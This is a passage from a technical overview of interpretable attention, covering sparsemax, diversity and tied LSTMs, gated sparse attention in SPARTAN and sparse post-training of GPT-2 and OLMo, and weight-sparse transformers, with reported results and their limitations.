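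Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse weights also point to a few influential words. They trained recurrent classifiers and small transformers on three data sets that Jain and Wallace had used. They then compared the attention weights with gradients, both for the input words and for the hidden states that attention averages. The table shows the average Kendall's $\tau$:

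| Model and data | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

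Sparsemax usually made the weights a better guide to which hidden states mattered. In the recurrent models this is partly automatic, because a hidden state with zero weight also has zero gradient. Agreement for the words fell in four comparisons, barely changed in one and rose clearly in one. Leave-one-out scores for the words also moved in both directions. These results are thin evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to which words mattered, but they don't suggest that it reliably makes attention a better one.

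The cause is that the encoder mixes information between words before attention is applied. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly influence on each hidden state was spread across the words, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. The recurrent IMDb model averaged 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. If an encoder has moved a word's information into a neighbouring hidden state, a heatmap with a single arrow is tidier but still points to the wrong word.

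Meister and colleagues also argue that sparser attention spreads importance over more words, but their own results suggest the opposite. A larger $\lambda$ means sparser attention, and they report correlations between $\lambda$ and this spread of −0.41 to −0.94. They cite Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made a different explanation method more useful.

### Keeping hidden states distinct

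If mixing is the problem, a designer can try to limit it. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) started from the finding that shuffling the attention weights often leaves a recurrent classifier's output unchanged. They suspected that this happens because the hidden states are too similar. For example, if two hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1), every weighted average of them has 10 as its first entry. A classifier that relies only on that entry gives the same answer whatever the weights are.

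They measured this similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state $h_t$ and the mean $\bar h$ of all $m$ hidden states:

$$\text{conicity}=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\cos(h_t,\bar h)$$

The two states above have a conicity of 0.995. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTM encoders, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The Diversity LSTM adds conicity to the training objective as a penalty. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, conicity:

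| Data | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) |
| Yelp | 95.6 (0.53) | 95.4 (0.06) | 96.0 (0.18) |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) |
| bAbI (two facts) | 40.1 (0.48) | 40.2 (0.05) | 56.1 (0.21) |
| CNN (questions) | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) |

Accuracy usually changed little, though both versions did clearly worse on CNN. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and removing hidden states in order of attention changed decisions much sooner. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

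These tests concern hidden states, but a distinct hidden state need not describe its own word. If an encoder stored each word in the next word's hidden state, its conicity could be very low, yet its heatmaps would highlight the word after the relevant one. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore trained a second network to pick a short list of words from which the classifier could nearly match its usual accuracy. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM put 47% of its attention on such words and the Diversity LSTM put 76%. This is better evidence about words than the hidden-state tests, although the lists came from a separate network for each model. Annotators also preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the task, but their preferences measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

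Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tied each hidden state to its word directly. One method, called tying, penalises the distance between the hidden state $h_t$ and the word's input vector $e_t$:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides 15% of the words at random and also trains the encoder to predict them. As a simpler baseline, Tutek and Šnajder attached the word's input vector to its hidden state. The table shows results for IMDB, with F1 scores in percent:

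| Training | F1 | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 |
| Input vector attached | 88.3 | −10.2 | −14.0 |
| Tying | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| Predicting hidden words | 87.5 | −22.8 | −26.5 |

Attaching the input vector made almost no difference, although it guarantees that every hidden state contains its word. The classifier could still use the mixed part of the state and ignore the rest. Tying worked better because it also penalises information from other words. This matters for transformers because their residual connections preserve information about each word but don't prevent mixing.

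Tutek and Šnajder also ran the classifier on one hidden state at a time. On AG News, single states from the ordinary model gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89, so almost any word's hidden state was enough to predict the class. Tying lowered the average to 0.62.

As in Vashishth and colleagues' shuffling tests, these drops do not show that the highest weight marks the most important word. Tutek and Šnajder call their methods far from foolproof and note that most of the data sets lack human annotations of the decisive words. The benefit may also shrink in deeper encoders. With three layers instead of one, equal weights lowered the tied model's F1 on IMDB by only 7.6 points. Tutek and Šnajder consider this experiment preliminary, and the benefit of predicting hidden words did not shrink in the same way.

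### Charging for every path

A recurrent encoder mixes information between words outside the attention layer, so making the attention weights sparse cannot limit that mixing. In a transformer, attention does all the mixing between positions, so a penalty on edges in every layer also limits the mixing. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) develops such a penalty for models that predict how the objects in a scene will move. Each object is a position, and an edge should mean that one object affects another's next state. Two billiard balls should have no edge between them when they are far apart, but they should gain one just before they collide.

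The model keeps softmax and adds a gate to each edge, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$B_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The model opens each gate at random with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, using the same $\sigma$ as in gated attention. For dot products of 4, −6 and −8, the gates open with probabilities of about 0.98, 0.002 and 0.0003, so the expected number of edges is 0.98. Subtracting 10 from all three dot products would leave softmax weights unchanged, but here it would nearly always close all three gates, so a head can output nothing.

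Random 0s and 1s have no useful gradient, so training uses a standard smooth approximation to them. To account for relays, Lei and colleagues count paths with the same multiplication as rollout, using gates instead of weights:

$$P=(B^{L}+I)\cdots(B^{2}+I)(B^{1}+I)$$

$P_{ij}$ is the number of paths from $j$ to $i$, including those that use residual connections. Training minimises the expected number of paths while keeping the prediction error at or below that of a model with every edge. Without that limit, a strong penalty can remove all the edges.

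Because the test scenes were simulated, Lei and colleagues knew which objects affected each other. In a version of the video game Pong, the gated model's learned graphs had an average of 1.51 wrong or missing edges. An ordinary transformer's graphs had 6.37, even with the weight cut-off that best matched the true graph. In CREATE, a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the figures were 1.17 and 6.29. The gated model's predictions were also slightly better in both.

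This is much better evidence than a plausible heatmap, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers gave the model separate, correctly outlined objects, and its training data included scenes with altered dynamics, such as different gravity. They do not prove when the method finds the true graph. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same gates and penalty to learn which parameters of a system influence which of its components.

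Smooth time series would be a harder test. In the earlier example with hourly readings, a model could replace the true lag of five hours with equal weights on four and six hours. A penalty would discourage this, because it takes two edges instead of one. But a single edge to the four-hour reading has no higher a penalty than the correct edge. If the limit on the error allows some slack, the penalty alone won't ensure that the model uses the correct one.

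### Removing edges from a trained language model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied these gates to language models that had already finished training. An open gate leaves ordinary attention unchanged, so they could start from the original parameters. Instead of paths, they counted the expected edges in each layer:

$$\mathbb{E}|B^{l}|=\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

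The two counts can differ a lot. If position 2 reads five other positions in the first layer and position 3 reads position 2 in the second, that last edge adds one to the edge count but six to the path count. A path penalty therefore discourages reading from mixed positions more strongly than an edge penalty does.

Draye and colleagues minimised the number of edges while keeping the usual prediction loss at or below a target $\tau$. Training alternates between two kinds of step, one for the model's parameters $\theta$ and one for a multiplier $\mu$:

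$$\max_{\mu>0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|B^{l}|+\mu\,(\text{loss}-\tau)\Big]$$

When the loss exceeds the target, $\mu$ grows and training puts more weight on prediction. When the loss is below the target, $\mu$ shrinks and training removes more edges. The researchers also trained the sparse model to imitate the original model's predictions. For the larger model, they updated only a small set of added parameters.

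| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Active attention edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 processor | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of their targets. The sparse models predict text slightly worse than the originals, since raising the loss by 0.02 increases perplexity by about 2%, and raising it by 0.04 increases perplexity by about 4%. A causal mask over 64 tokens permits 2,080 edges. If the percentage refers to those edges, an average GPT-2 head kept fewer than five, and most positions in a given head attended to nothing.

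As a small demonstration, Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers, one with the penalty and one without. The model without the penalty spread information over almost all positions. In the first layer of the sparse model, each digit of the answer attended to the digits being added. In the second layer, it attended to the carried digit, but only if there was one. The sparse model had the penalty from the start of training, so it illustrates sparse attention in general rather than a change to an already trained model.

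To compare the language models, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that explained 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. They ranked the components by patching them one at a time and kept only the highest-ranked ones. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the original model needed 61 heads and the sparse model needed 9, which showed clean induction patterns. Across this and other tasks, including the one with Mary and John, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

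Part of the reduction in edges is automatic, since a closed gate cannot belong to a circuit. The sparse models had over 200 times fewer active edges overall, so the circuits shrank less than the graph did. The ranking tests each component alone, which works poorly when several components can do the same job, so a better search might find smaller circuits in the original models. Draye and colleagues compared the sparse models with the originals, not with ordinary models given the same additional training.

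Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to explain. The sparse GPT-2 needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the effect of one feature on another. Computing these scores for a whole graph took minutes instead of hours. With the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. In those five heads, features for "large" and "opposite" most influenced the keys, and features for quoted text most influenced the queries.

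### What a closed gate leaves open

In the three-position example, suppose that the gates for positions 1 and 3 are closed. The head's output is then $0.2\times2.0=0.40$, and the graph shows a single edge, from position 2. But the gates act after softmax, so position 1 still takes up 0.7 of the weight. Deleting position 1 from the input would raise the weight on position 2 to 0.67 and more than triple the output, to 1.33. A missing edge therefore means that the head moved no content from one position to another, but the first position may still have affected the second.

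Applying the gates before softmax would close this loophole, but the remaining weights would then have to add up to one, so every position would need at least one edge. Gates applied after softmax don't impose this requirement, which may explain why the first token lost most of its attention in the sparse GPT-2. It received almost none from the sixth layer onwards, whereas in the original model it received heavy attention throughout the later layers. However, softmax could still assign weight to the first token when its gate is closed, so the gates may be hiding the attention sink rather than removing it.

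The short training sequences are another limitation. Draye and colleagues partly addressed it in an experiment they describe as preliminary, training ordinary and sparse versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its edges active, the sparse version found a hidden fact in a long text 91.9% of the time, and the ordinary version 91.8%. This shows that sparse attention can preserve performance on longer texts, but they did not test whether the circuits stayed small.

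The sparse model also differs from the original. On two tasks, only 40–50% of GPT-2's most important heads were the same before and after the additional training. Within matching heads, 5–10% of the edges agreed with the original's largest weights, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues say they intended to simplify the computation, not to preserve it. Their graphs can explain the sparse model to people who use it in place of the original, but using them to explain the original requires separate evidence that it works the same way.

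### Sparse parameters instead of sparse attention

Even for a single attention edge, the head's query and key may depend on hundreds of entries in the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) lists sparse parameters alongside sparse attention as a way to build interpretability into a model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models of Python code with sparse parameters. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each parameter matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

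An edge in their circuits is a nonzero parameter joining two units, such as an entry of the residual stream and an entry of a key. These parameters therefore help produce attention edges. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many of these edges as circuits in ordinary models with the same loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 units and 9 edges. An early feed-forward layer computes one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the final position attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A reader can tell from a few parameters why the attention edge forms and what information it carries.

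Another circuit shows why a readable model may still have an uninformative heatmap. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Its attention weights are nearly equal everywhere, because the values carry the information about brackets. A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

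A prediction that succeeds on new inputs is strong evidence for an explanation, but not every circuit has passed such a test. Gao and colleagues found the circuits by replacing as many units as possible with their average activity while keeping performance on the task high. The remaining units might solve the task in a way that the complete model does not. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but also presented evidence of such a mismatch. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that full confidence would require a stricter test than theirs.

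Later studies have reached different conclusions about sparse parameters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing parameters from a vision transformer made the remaining ones more modular but did not make the computation more modular.

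The computing power required is a larger obstacle here than for sparse attention. Models with sparse parameters need 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect these sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

They have therefore begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They train a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate its internal activity into that of an existing ordinary model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used the bridges to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.
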